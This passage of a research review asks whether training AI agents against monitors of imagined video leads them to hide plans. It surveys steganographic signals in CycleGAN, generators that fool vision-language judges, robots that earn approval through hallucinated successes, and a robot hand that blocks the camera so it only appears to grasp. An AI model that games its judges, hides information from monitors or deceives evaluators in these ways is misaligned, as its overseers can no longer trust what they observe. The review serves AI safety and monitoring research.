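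Utz and colleagues' remedy relied on the hidden signal being fine-grained. They split each generated image into patterns of different fineness, as JPEG compression does, and deleted the finest half before passing the image to the second network. The discriminator still saw the unfiltered image. With this filter in place throughout training, they no longer observed hidden information. The generated images still didn't always match the original masks, but the masks the second network recovered now matched the images, so the researchers could use the recovered masks as labels.

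They then trained a nucleus-finding program on each artificial dataset and tested it on 53 real images. In the table, precision is the share of detected nuclei that were real, recall is the share of real nuclei that the program found, and F1 combines the two. A detection counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the true outline.

| Training images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
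| Ordinary CycleGAN | 74.3% | 63.7% | 68.6% |
| Finest patterns removed | 94.0% | 61.1% | 74.0% |
| Denoising network instead of filter | 92.3% | 62.8% | 74.7% |
| Random noise added instead | 87.0% | 39.8% | 50.3% |

The denoising network scored slightly better than the filter, but it left some of the hidden signal and did worse when the researchers required closer overlap. The added noise made training unstable, so results varied widely between runs. On a second, more uniform set of images, CycleGAN had hidden less, and the filter raised F1 only from 92.1% to 94.1%.

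The filter also removed real detail, such as small bright spots inside the nuclei. The second network could recover outlines without these spots, but a robot might need similar detail, such as the thin edge of a glass. Engineers could filter only the action network's copy of the video and show the monitor the unfiltered version, but the robot would then have to work from blurrier predictions. Training might also move the signal into coarser patterns that would survive the filter but might be easier to see.

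Chu and colleagues proposed to remedy this differently, by giving the map an extra channel that could carry the missing information openly. For a robot, such a channel would reduce the pressure to hide information in the video, but a monitor would have to understand the channel too.

### Writing the number instead of drawing it

An image can also fool a judge without any invisible signal. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. They treated each step as an action and based the reward on the finished picture. In one set of experiments, the judge was LLaVA, a vision-language model that described the picture. A program then scored how close the description was in meaning to the original request.

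This often worked as intended. The pictures became much more faithful to requests for animals riding bicycles, playing chess or washing dishes. Before training, the generator had never produced some of these, such as a dolphin riding a bike. The improvement also carried over to new animals and activities.

When prompts asked for a particular number of animals, however, the generator learned to add text to the picture that resembled the number, and LLaVA treated the text as evidence of the count. For example, a picture meant to show six turtles had eight, with "sixx ttutttas" written above them.

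A person would notice this immediately, as they would the hardcoded functions in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Some other changes were harder to interpret. Nearly all the animal pictures drifted towards a cartoon style, although the reward did not specify a style. Black and colleagues suggested that LLaVA might recognise cartoons more easily, or that the generator's original training data might mostly show animals doing such things in cartoons.

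The researchers knew of no general way to prevent this over-optimisation. They took their examples of good results from the last saved version of each model before its pictures began to deteriorate. They also cited evidence that a KL penalty might achieve no more than stopping training early.

### Higher scores and worse pictures

In *GDRO*, a later paper, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a judge's score and people's opinions. They trained the image generator FLUX.1 to put requested words into pictures, for example on shop signs. The judge was text-recognition software (OCR), which gave only half marks to correct but slanted lettering. Training with Flow-GRPO, an existing reinforcement-learning method, raised the score from 0.58 to 0.95, partly because the generator made the words so large and straight that they crowded out the rest of the scene. In one picture, a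 map became a giant banner.

The researchers showed 21 people 20 sets of pictures, each with one picture from every model in the table, and asked them to choose a winner. Ties make up the remaining votes.

| Model | OCR score | Voted best quality | Voted best match to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 33% | 27% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier version | 0.87 | 18% | 17% |
| Flow-GRPO, later version | 0.95 | 8% | 10% |
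| GDRO, the researchers' own method | 0.87 | 34% | 33% |

When people judged only the accuracy of the words, they rated the trained models as tied in 83% of cases. The last increase in the score, from 0.87 to 0.95, therefore brought little improvement that people could see, while the pictures got worse. Two models with the same score of 0.87 also differed greatly in quality, so the score alone was not enough to identify which had found the shortcut. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

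*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that learned different shortcuts from a different judge. It added people to scenes because the judge gave such images higher scores, and its images drifted towards anime. Early in training, the judge's score rose along with a separate measure of quality that was not used in training. Later the separate measure levelled off or fell. Baker and colleagues had seen a similar sequence in their coding model.

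### Whether several judges help

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains why visual judges are easy to exploit. A judge trained on human ratings is reliable only for pictures like the ones people rated, and optimisation can push the generator towards other kinds. A judge that follows a rule, such as checking a picture for certain words, ignores everything the rule leaves out.

A strong KL penalty limits the damage but also slows learning and discourages the generator from discovering better pictures. He and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only where the judge looks untrustworthy. For each picture $x$ they compute

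$$U(x)=w_0(x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K}w_n(x),$$

where $w_0(x)$ is the share of other pictures in the batch that $x$ beats according to the judge used for training, and $w_1,\dots,w_K$ are the same shares according to $K$ judges kept out of the reward. If the training judge ranks a picture above 95% of the others, while two outside judges rank it above 40% and 50%, then $U$ is 0.5 and the picture is suspect. They report that penalising only the most suspect pictures, about a tenth of each batch, was enough to prevent reward hacking. An engineer could compare monitors of rendered rollouts in the same way.

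This works only if the judges make different mistakes. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found a mistake that many judges share. The researchers trained the image generator Janus-Pro against a judge of human preference, an object detector, a judge of whether the picture matched the request, and a combination of the first two. With all four, the generator produced distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head.

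Hong and colleagues then assembled 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one visibly flawed, and tested eight existing judges on them. The judges scored the clean picture higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Hong and colleagues also built a judge to detect such flaws, using about 200 examples, and it reached 80%. Adding this judge to the reward reduced the distortions.

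Combining judges can still help. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a generator simplified or dropped backgrounds when it was rewarded only for including the right objects, and that adding a judge of human preference restored richer scenes. Hong and colleagues found that their combination of judges helped only partly, with colours still oversaturated and objects still distorted.

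The distorted objects are the more worrying finding for rendered rollouts. A monitor has to detect errors such as the arm passing through the cup or the water disappearing, because they can make a dangerous push look safe. A world model's prediction loss would discourage such errors in familiar situations, whereas these image generators were trained mainly on the judges' scores. Still, a monitor that checks only for an upright cup could approve a physically impossible video.

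### Misleading images without a plan to deceive

Optimisation made the images misleading in all of these experiments, although none of the systems planned to conceal anything. CycleGAN hid photographs because faint patterns in its maps reduced its reconstruction error without making the maps look less real. Black and colleagues' generator wrote numbers because pictures containing writing scored better. Neither result required the system to represent a viewer.

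The experiments support the first part of the hypothesis about hidden plans, since training can make a picture satisfy its judge without making it more truthful. They don't test whether bad behaviour would persist, because the image generators only produced pictures. CycleGAN comes closest to the third part, because a second network produced its output from information that a viewer of the map couldn't see. In a robot, the second network's output could be the arm's movement.

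## Robot policies trained on imagined video that a model or a person judges

Researchers can compare the imagined video a judge approved with what the robot then did. They can't do this with an image generator, which can fool its judge but takes no action afterwards. Searches of preprints and the wider web in October 2026 again found no experiment that penalised an agent's rendered rollouts and then checked whether the agent had learned to hide its plans.

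Some published work addresses parts of this question. *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs* (2026) studies whether reinforcement learning makes the reasoning of vision-language models harder to monitor, but that reasoning is text, and the monitor never sees an image. *Chain-of-Image Generation* (2025) splits image generation into steps and treats the process as monitorable only if people can read each step and the steps determine the result. However, no agent acts on those images. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) reports that a world action model under attack can generate normal-looking futures while producing wrong actions. This shows that a model's imagined futures can stop matching its actions, but not that a monitor's penalty would cause the mismatch.

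The closest existing practice to training agents against monitors of their imagined futures is a method of training robots that spread in 2026. A policy practises inside a video world model, and a judge watches the imagined video and decides whether the robot did its task. That verdict is the reward. The judge does not assess safety, but these experiments still optimise a policy against a judge of imagined video and then measure what the robot does in reality.

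### Learning from GPT-4o's verdicts

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, started with a policy that had learned to control a tabletop robot arm from recorded demonstrations. They then improved it without moving the arm:

1. The policy receives a picture of a scene and an instruction, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and outputs five small movements.
2. The world model predicts the camera images that would follow. The policy reacts to those images with more movements, and the cycle continues for up to 40 steps.
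3. GPT-4o looks at every third frame and returns 1 if the robot completed the instruction and 0 if it didn't. Its prompt warns that the video may contain artefacts.
4. After eight attempts at the same task, training makes the movements in approved attempts more likely and those in rejected attempts less likely.

The strength of the last step depends on how unusual an approval is. If $r_k$ is the verdict on attempt $k$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight verdicts, the policy update weights that attempt by

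$$\hat A_k=\frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If GPT-4o approves two of the eight attempts, each approved attempt has a weight of about 1.6 and each rejected one about −0.5. If it approves only one, that attempt has a weight of about 2.5. The larger weight helps the policy learn from a rare success on a hard task. But a mistaken approval gets the same weight as a correct one, and on hard tasks it will often be the only approval in its group.

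The researchers tested the trained policy on a real arm. The table compares it with the original policy and with two alternatives. One imitated the imagined videos that a vision-language model had approved. The other trained in a conventional simulator that engineers had built to resemble the test scenes.

| Task on the real arm | Original policy | Imitating approved videos | Conventional simulator | World-Gymnast |
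|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

The standard errors are mostly 10 points or less, so chance can't explain the two large gains. World-Gymnast's training tasks didn't include any of these four, whereas the policy from the conventional simulator had trained on all of them. A policy that had only learned to score well with GPT-4o in certain scenes probably wouldn't have improved at new tasks on a real table. Real-world success rose even though the training left out the KL penalty that had kept language models honest in the probe experiments.

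The share of imagined videos that the judge, a vision-language model, counted as successful also rose, from 58% to 74% on new starting images of the training tasks. So training on imagined videos that a judge scores can make the videos look better because the robot has improved, which is what engineers would want from a safety monitor too.

Imitating the approved videos helped much less, although it used the same world model and a similar judge. Sharma and colleagues suggest that imitation is more vulnerable to errors by the world model and the judge, while reinforcement learning lets the policy explore and learn more general behaviour. They didn't test this explanation. They also let the policy practise in imagination from the first camera image of the test scenes. Its success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally became worse at other tasks.

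None of this shows how the method would treat harm, because GPT-4o judged only whether the robot had completed the instruction. An arm that fetched the kettle but knocked over a cup would probably get a 1. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related point about what world models retain. They note that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in the detail that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. Sharma and colleagues warn that policies could exploit "hallucinated physics", and they recommend rigorous safety checks before anyone uses such a policy where mistakes are dangerous.

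### Imagined grasps that fail in reality

An example in *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports the warning. A robot arm's world model predicts a successful grasp, but the real attempt fails. The paper calls such a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes a hallucination. The video looks plausible, so a judge has no obvious reason to reject it.

Errors of this kind build up for two reasons. First, a video world model generates a short stretch of frames, then uses its own frames as the starting point for the next stretch, so a slightly misplaced gripper affects every later prediction. If each stretch has a 95% chance of staying faithful to reality, ten in a row have only a 60% chance. Second, the policy changes during training. The world model learned from recordings of the original policy, and as the new policy tries different movements, the model has to predict situations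 that the recordings hardly cover.

Training then favours the world model's errors that look like success. Suppose the arm really succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the world model shows a success in 5% of the attempts that would fail. About 31% of the approved videos then show a success that wouldn't really happen. If the arm succeeds in only 1% of its attempts, the share rises to 83%. When a particular careless grasp reliably produces a false success, the policy earns the full reward every time it uses that grasp, while careful grasps sometimes fail even in imagination. The policy learns to use the careless grasp more often, without ever having to represent that the grasp doesn't work.

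Jiang and colleagues first made the world model more stable. It always receives the first real camera image as input, which stops the scene from drifting, and they add a little noise to recent frames during training so that it learns not to rely completely on its own output. They then started some of the policy's training rollouts from recorded frames just before the point where the original policy tends to fail, such as the moment before the gripper closes, rather than from the beginning of the task. The world model then has to predict only a few stretches of video to reach the outcome, so fewer errors accumulate and it is more likely to show a failed grasp as a failure.

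Their remaining remedy is to refit the world model as the policy changes. They recorded 1,500 attempts by the original policy, trained the world model on them, and improved the policy in imagination. Then they recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, refitted the world model to these, and continued training. The new recordings contain whatever habits the policy had picked up, including any that worked only in imagination.

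WoVR was tested on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, where a physics simulator stands in for reality. The original policy had learned from one demonstration per task, and its success rate averaged 40.5% over four sets of ten tasks. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains policies in a video world model, raised the average to 50.9%, and WoVR raised it to 69.5%. Reinforcement learning directly in the simulator, with the same 2,500 recorded attempts per set, reached 44.6%. On the hardest set, which has long tasks, WMPO brought no improvement, while WoVR raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%. Where the original policy was already strong, at 88.1%, the differences were smaller, with WMPO reaching 92.4% and WoVR 96.0%.

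The gains carried over to physical robots. Across three tasks on a precise Franka arm, average success rose from 51% to 80%, while WMPO reached about 65%. On a less precise arm, average success rose from about 16% to 29%.

To see what each remedy contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time on two of the LIBERO sets:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 50.0% |
| No refitting, 1,500 recordings of the original policy | 75.8% |
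| No refitting, 2,500 recordings of the original policy | 77.5% |
| Refitting, but every rollout starts at the beginning | 79.7% |
| Both remedies | 82.5% |

Refitting the world model on another 1,000 recordings of the old policy added 1.7 points, whereas 1,000 recordings of the new policy added 6.7, so the world model had mostly lacked data on the new policy's behaviour. Even without refitting, the policy gained more than 25 points, so most of the benefit came from practice in a world model that still contained exploitable errors.

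The training curves come closest to showing a monitor being misled. Before the refit, success in imagination could keep rising while success in the test environment lagged behind. Someone who watched only the imagined videos would have overestimated the policy. After the refit, the two curves matched more closely.

WoVR's usual judge was a small image classifier trained on examples of success. The researchers also tried a judge based on a vision-language model, which scored progress from 0 to 10. With this judge, the policy learned faster at first and ended at a similar level, but rollouts took about three times as long. Both judges receive only the predicted images, so the world model's errors are a problem for either one.

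### Discounting unreliable video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, add a second judge that estimates how far a predicted video can be trusted. To train it, they had the world model predict video from the actions recorded in successful and failed episodes. They then compared each stretch of eight predicted frames with the real ones, using measures of visual similarity, depth, object motion and image quality. They averaged the four measures and inverted the result to get a hallucination score, where 0 means a faithful video and 1 a bad one. Because an imagined future has no real frames to compare against, they trained a network to predict this score from the generated frames, the actions and two reference images.

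During training, the score $H$ reduces the reward $R$ from the judge of task success:

$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R.$$

With $\alpha=1$, a success with a hallucination score of 0.6 counts as 0.4. The best value of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.3 to 1, depending on the set of tasks. A stronger discount removes more false successes but also discards useful practice in videos whose only flaws are visual.

Like World-Gymnast, HaWMPO compares each attempt with the others in its group of eight and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the discount when a hallucinated success is the only success in the group. Its weight is then about 2.5 whatever the discount. The discount does lower the weight of a hallucinated success when the group also contains a genuine one. For example, if the genuine success has a discounted reward of 0.9, the hallucinated one has 0.4, and the other six attempts fail, the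 weights of the two successes are about 2.2 and 0.7, whereas both would be 1.6 without the discount. The method therefore protects least on tasks that the policy can hardly do yet, where false successes are also most common. Subtracting a penalty from the reward of every hallucinated attempt, including those that earned nothing, would avoid the cancellation, but it might also discourage the policy from trying anything unfamiliar.

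On three sets of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 56.8% for WMPO and 60.9% for a version of WoVR without the refitting step. On two tasks with a real G1 robot, including hanging headphones on a stand, success rose from 27 of 40 attempts (67.5%) to 32 of 40 (80%). The sample is small, so Chen and colleagues reasonably call the real-world evidence preliminary. They also describe their score as a proxy that can't guarantee physical validity.

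The second judge's design is useful for a safety monitor because the judge receives the actions as well as the video. It can therefore detect when a video of a gentle push accompanies commands for a hard one, at least if its training data contained similar mismatches. However, its score is also part of the reward, so with enough training a policy might find actions whose false videos the judge fails to detect.

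### Judges that see success too early

A policy can earn false rewards even when the video is accurate. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg. The video came from an ordinary simulator instead of a world model, so it had no world-model physics errors. A vision-language model judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded, and its verdicts were the only reward. These rewards increased over training, but the robot never completed the task in any of five repetitions.

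The footage showed that this happened because the judge often marked an attempt as successful as soon as the robot picked up the nut. The judge also missed some real successes, but the premature approvals did more damage because the policy learned to trigger them.

The researchers' remedy was to improve the judge's instructions before the robot started learning. A second vision-language model looked at a handful of demonstrations and at the judge's mistakes, and rewrote the description of the task. The procedure kept a new description $p$ if it increased

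$$\mathrm{TNR}(p)+0.01\,\mathrm{TPR}(p),$$

where the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of failures that the judge recognises and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successes. This gives almost all the weight to avoiding false approvals. It also creates a trap, since a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The researchers therefore ran the procedure several times from different starting points and took the best result. Policies that learned from the improved judge did better than those using other vision-language judges in a range of simulated tasks, and the method also worked on a real robot.

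Vision-language models make similar mistakes about imagined video. *RoboWorld* (2026) used one to grade rollouts from a world model on a scale from 0 to 5. The grader generally ranked policies correctly and detected when objects fell apart or changed shape after the gripper touched them. But it was more lenient than people, and it gave scores of 4 and 5 to some videos in which the scene had hardly changed. *RoboWorld* used the grades only to evaluate policies, but if they had been the reward, a policy could have earned some high scores by doing nothing.

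A safety monitor that is too generous would miss harm that is in the video, whereas an overly generous judge of success sees a result that isn't. A model's tendency to see completed tasks that aren't there therefore doesn't show how often it would overlook a falling cup. But Gumbsch and colleagues' experiment shows that a judge can rank most videos sensibly and still be useless as a reward, because training pushes the policy toward the videos the judge gets wrong.

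### People as judges

Researchers had people judge imagined behaviour before these systems existed. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed ReQueST, a method for situations where an agent would have to do something dangerous to learn that it was dangerous. A world model trained on recordings generates hypothetical behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from these labels to predict how the person would label other steps. The agent then plans using both models.

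ReQueST doesn't wait for informative behaviour to turn up. It searches for it by choosing the sequence

$$\tau^{\star}=\arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau)+\kappa\,\log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label would be and $p$ is the probability that the world model assigns to the sequence. A small $\kappa$ allows sequences so strange that a person can't make sense of them, and a large one allows only ordinary ones. $J$ has four versions. One looks for behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, one for behaviour unlike anything labelled so far, and one for behaviour that the reward model considers terrible, so that the person sees enough unsafe examples. The fourth looks for behaviour that the reward model considers excellent. If the person disagrees, the method has found a case that an agent could have exploited, and the new label corrects it before any agent does.

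In a simple navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. In these experiments, programs that gave the correct label stood in for human users, so the results don't show whether people would have noticed the problems.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) worked with real users. Instead of running the resource-intensive search, their method, DROPJ, has the user play a racing game for a few minutes inside the learned world model, where crashes are harmless. The user then watches pairs of short clips decoded from these sessions, picks the better clip in each pair, and can add a justification, such as that the car in the other clip drove onto the grass.

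The justification changes how much the reward model learns from the choice. It predicts the probability that a person prefers the first clip from the difference between the two clips' total rewards, $S_0$ and $S_1$:

$$P(\text{first})=\frac{e^{S_0}}{e^{S_0}+e^{S_1}}.$$

One suggested setting gives an ordinary preference for the first clip the label 0.75, which the model fits best when $S_0-S_1=\ln 3\approx 1.1$. A preference justified by safety gets the label 1, which no finite difference fits exactly, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that safety justifications could make the car significantly safer in the actual game, though sometimes it performed worse or became less safe in other ways.

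DROPJ comes closest to a safety monitor of the systems in this section that judge imagined images, but the human verdicts train only its reward model. The world model learns from recordings and then stays fixed, and the agent searches for a new plan as it drives, so nothing teaches the world model to generate safer-looking clips. Like any planner, the agent can still choose plans that exploit errors in the world model or the reward model.

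People also make mistakes that an agent can learn to exploit. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object by having people compare videos of its attempts. The hand learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* attributes the failure to the single viewpoint. The evaluators couldn't tell a grasp from a hand in front of the object, so their approval rewarded both. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

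The video was an accurate recording of the simulation, so this is a real example of the SmartVault problem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues more generally that training on human or AI preferences makes the evaluator the target of optimisation. How well the result serves the evaluator's purpose then depends on what the evaluator can see.

### Exploitation and obfuscation

In all these failures, a judge approves behaviour that doesn't work, but an agent can exploit the errors of a world model or a judge without having a hidden plan. It has a hidden plan only if it also bases its decision on information that the video leaves out. The table compares the studies with the hypothesis's three claims.

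| Study | Did the judge approve more? | Did the failures persist? | Was the decision made outside the rendering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-Gymnast | Yes | Mostly no, real success rose on three of four tasks | Not tested |
| WoVR before refitting | Yes | Partly, success in the test environment lagged behind | Not tested, and errors of the world model explain the gap |
| HaWMPO | Not reported | Fewer failures | Not tested |
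| Gumbsch and colleagues, original judge | Yes | Yes, the robot never succeeded | No sign of it, the video showed the unfinished task |
| OpenAI's robot hand | Yes | Yes | No sign of it, the camera angle explains the approval |

The first claim has broad support, in the sense that training raises a judge's approval. World-Gymnast shows that approval can rise because the robot has actually improved. The second claim holds where the judge or the camera was poor, and partly holds where the world model was poor. No study supports the third claim.

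WoVR gives some evidence that the gap between its imagined and measured success came from exploitation. Recordings of the new policy narrowed the gap, as one would expect if the world model had simply been unable to predict how the new movements would turn out.

These systems had almost no opportunity to develop hidden plans, so the lack of evidence for the third claim is only weak evidence against it. The policy and the world model were separate networks, and the verdict trained only the policy, which could change the video only by choosing different movements. The policy also had no incentive to behave differently in real scenes, because it was never rewarded for real outcomes.

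In World-Gymnast, the verdict was also essentially the whole reward, so the robot had nothing to gain from a harmful shortcut beyond the approval itself. Baker and colleagues' coding model, by contrast, earned one reward for passing tests and lost another for suspicious reasoning, and hiding the cheat let it keep both. A direct test would have to copy the coding experiment more closely. It would reward the arm for reaching the kettle quickly on a real or simulated table, penalise it when a monitor detects the cup falling in its imagined video, and use both signals to train a network that produces the video as well as the actions.

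## Tests of whether the imagined video drives the action

How easily such a network could hide a plan depends on how much its actions rely on its video. Researchers can measure this reliance in a working robot by altering or removing the imagined future, keeping the camera image and the instruction the same, and checking whether the robot moves differently. If its movements hardly change, the cost $c$ of hiding a harmful plan from the monitor is probably low.

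The first version of this test compares separately trained policies, only some of which imagine the future before acting, to show whether a policy can do the task without imagining. The second edits the imagined future inside a single trained policy to show whether that policy uses it. The results can differ, since one policy may rely on its imagined video for a task that another can do without one. Both tests matter for hidden plans, because a policy that uses its video might learn to act without it if training penalizes what the video shows.

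### Policies that skip the video

World action models that imagine before acting split the choice of action into two steps. For a camera image $o$, an instruction $\ell$, a future video $v$ and a run of actions $a$,

$$p(a\mid o,\ell)=\int p(v\mid o,\ell)\,p(a\mid o,\ell,v)\,dv.$$

The model predicts what should happen, then works out the movements that fit. The left-hand side doesn't contain the video, so a network could in principle learn to go straight from the camera image to the action.

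Yuan, Dong and colleagues tested this in *Fast-WAM* (March 2026) with four policies built on the same pretrained video generator. One, also called Fast-WAM, predicts video only in training, and its action network never has access to the predicted frames. Two others also predict video when choosing actions. One of these produces video and actions together, and the other finishes the video before it derives the actions. The fourth has Fast-WAM's design but is trained without video prediction. The table gives their success rates on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated two-arm tasks, and on LIBERO.

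| Policy | Learns to predict video | Imagines before acting | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions together | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

In this comparison, learning to predict video during training added 8 points on RoboTwin, presumably because it taught the network how objects move. Imagining the future when acting added nothing on RoboTwin and less than a point on LIBERO. On a real robot that folded towels, the policy without video training succeeded only 10% of the time, while the other three performed about as well as one another. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to choose its actions, compared with 810 for the version that finishes its video first.

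The versions differed more on some individual tasks than they did on average. Averaged over tidy and randomised scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in about 94% of trials, while the two imagining versions succeeded in 51% and 54%. The imagining versions did better at moving a stapler onto a pad, with 83% and 87% against about 71% for Fast-WAM. The imagined video therefore probably influenced the policies that generated it, sometimes for the worse, although separately trained networks can also differ by chance.

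The result means that a robot can choose good actions from the camera image without using the video. The action network in the video-first version also receives the current camera image. If a penalty made the robot's videos misleading, the network could learn to rely on the camera image instead, with almost no loss of performance on tasks like these.

### Corrupting the pictures and reversing their order

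In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, a Samsung study, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the imagined futures inside trained policies. They used two designs in which the action part can read the imagined video while both are being generated. Each imagined future had two blocks of latent numbers, one for an earlier stretch of time and one for a later stretch.

One edit corrupted the content. It mixed each block with noise, up to a strength of 0.5, while preserving the mean and variance of each channel. The other edit reversed the order by swapping the two blocks. Neither changed the part of the input that represented the present. At full strength, the edits had these effects:

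| Edit | Familiar tasks: change in actions | Familiar tasks: fall in success | Shifted conditions: change in actions | Shifted conditions: fall in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content corrupted | Under 1% | Not substantial | Under 1% | Not substantial |
| Order reversed | 2.3–2.4% | 6–11 points | 12.8–14.4% | 24–32 points |

The study reports the drops in success as percentages without saying whether they are relative changes or percentage points. They are almost certainly percentage points, because the study also gives the gap between success rates of 79.84% and 77.33% as "2.51%".

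The familiar tasks involved a simulated humanoid with two dexterous hands. The shifted conditions came from LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, layout and other features of LIBERO's tasks. Because the two columns come from different benchmarks, the shift may not explain the whole difference between them.

The pictures in such videos can be considerably degraded while the robot acts as before. If a monitor approves a video because the cup looks intact, that approval is based on little evidence about why the arm is moving. The order of events affects these policies more, so a monitor should at least check which way things move from frame to frame.

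The edits don't show that the video's content is irrelevant, though. Noise at half strength may leave the rough layout of a scene readable, and Tang and colleagues never replaced the video of one movement with the video of another. In the kettle example, the decisive edit would be to give the arm a video of a gentle push when it had imagined a hard one, and see how hard it pushed.

The corruption test gives some reassurance about secret signals. Random noise destroyed the faint patterns in CycleGAN's maps, so if these robots had depended on similar patterns, corrupting the content should have changed their actions much more than it did. The edit preserved the channel averages, so a signal carried by them could have survived. But nothing in the robots' training encouraged them to develop a secret signal.

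### When the imagined future matters

Tang and colleagues also compared designs in which the action part can read the imagined future with designs in which it can't. Access to the imagined future lowered success on the familiar tasks by 2 to 4 points but raised success under shifted conditions by 15 to 16 points. Several other studies from 2026 found a similar pattern, and their results qualify Fast-WAM's.

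In *GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026), a robot imagines a single frame about three seconds ahead. It generates the frame in the background and uses it for roughly four runs of actions, each 0.8 seconds long. In simulated kitchens with layouts and objects it had not seen in training, the robot succeeded in 72.2% of trials, compared with 64.4% for a policy with the same network, data and amount of training but no imagined frame. In a series of runs with different look-ahead times, success rose from 66.3% at 1.4 seconds to 71.6% at 3 seconds. Over very short periods the scene barely changes, so the imagined frame adds little to what the camera shows.

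Wang and colleagues then edited a slightly simpler version of the trained policy. Setting the imagined frame's features to zero cut success from 71.5% to 61.6%, below the success rate of the policy that had never had a frame to use. Training had randomly dropped some of these features, so zeroing them did not give the network an entirely new kind of input. Another test showed that particular content in the frame affected this robot's actions. The researchers overwrote small patches of the imagined frame with the matching patches of the present scene, and the actions changed most when the patch showed the point of contact, such as the gripper at the edge of a cabinet door.

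This is compatible with the Samsung result if robots use the rough layout of the imagined scene and ignore fine visual detail. GlanceWAM's success rate stayed between 69.8% and 71.7% whether the generator refined its frame once or 30 times, even though the frames differed visibly in sharpness. That is fairly good news for monitoring, since the layout shows whether a cup is on the table or the floor, though it might not distinguish a gentle push from a hard one if both leave the cup standing.

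Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, made the most controlled comparison. Their two policies had the same video network, data and training budget, and differed only in whether the action network could attend to the imagined future. On LIBERO's ordinary tasks, the policies scored less than a point apart. The researchers then made the tests harder by altering the scenes, by cutting the demonstrations from 40 or 50 per task to 10, and by leaving one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks out of training.

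In a variant of the last test, the video network was also trained on recordings of the omitted tasks, without the robot's actions. The policy with access to its imagined future succeeded in 69.9% of trials, and the policy without access succeeded in 5.9%. The video network had learned from the recordings what doing the task looks like, and the action network had learned from other tasks how to bring about what the imagined video shows. Without access to the imagined future, the action network couldn't benefit from the recordings.

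In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap after training on DROID, a dataset of 95,000 varied recordings of a robot arm in real scenes. In environments that weren't in the training data, Fast-WAM sometimes handled objects that the instruction hadn't mentioned, or gave up on the right object after a missed grasp. A policy that first generated a video rarely failed.

| Study and test | Without the imagined future | With it |
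|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, familiar tasks | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| Same, altered scenes | 53.8% | 67.7% |
| Same, 10 demonstrations per task | 88.5% | 97.0% |
| Same, new tasks seen only on video | 5.9% | 69.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, new kitchens | 64.4% | 72.2% |
| Kapoor and colleagues, new environments in simulation | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| Same, new environments on a real arm | 13.3% | 80.0% |

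The results in the last two rows each come from three tasks, with 20 trials per task in each setting. On altered LIBERO tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found a much smaller advantage of 3 to 7 points, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the data and the test.

The likely explanation follows from the equation for world action models. Where demonstrations are plentiful, the camera image and the instruction almost determine what a demonstrator would do next, so the imagined video adds little. In a new situation, there are no demonstrations to support a direct mapping from image to action, but the video network has learned from a much wider range of recordings, so its prediction can still guide the arm.

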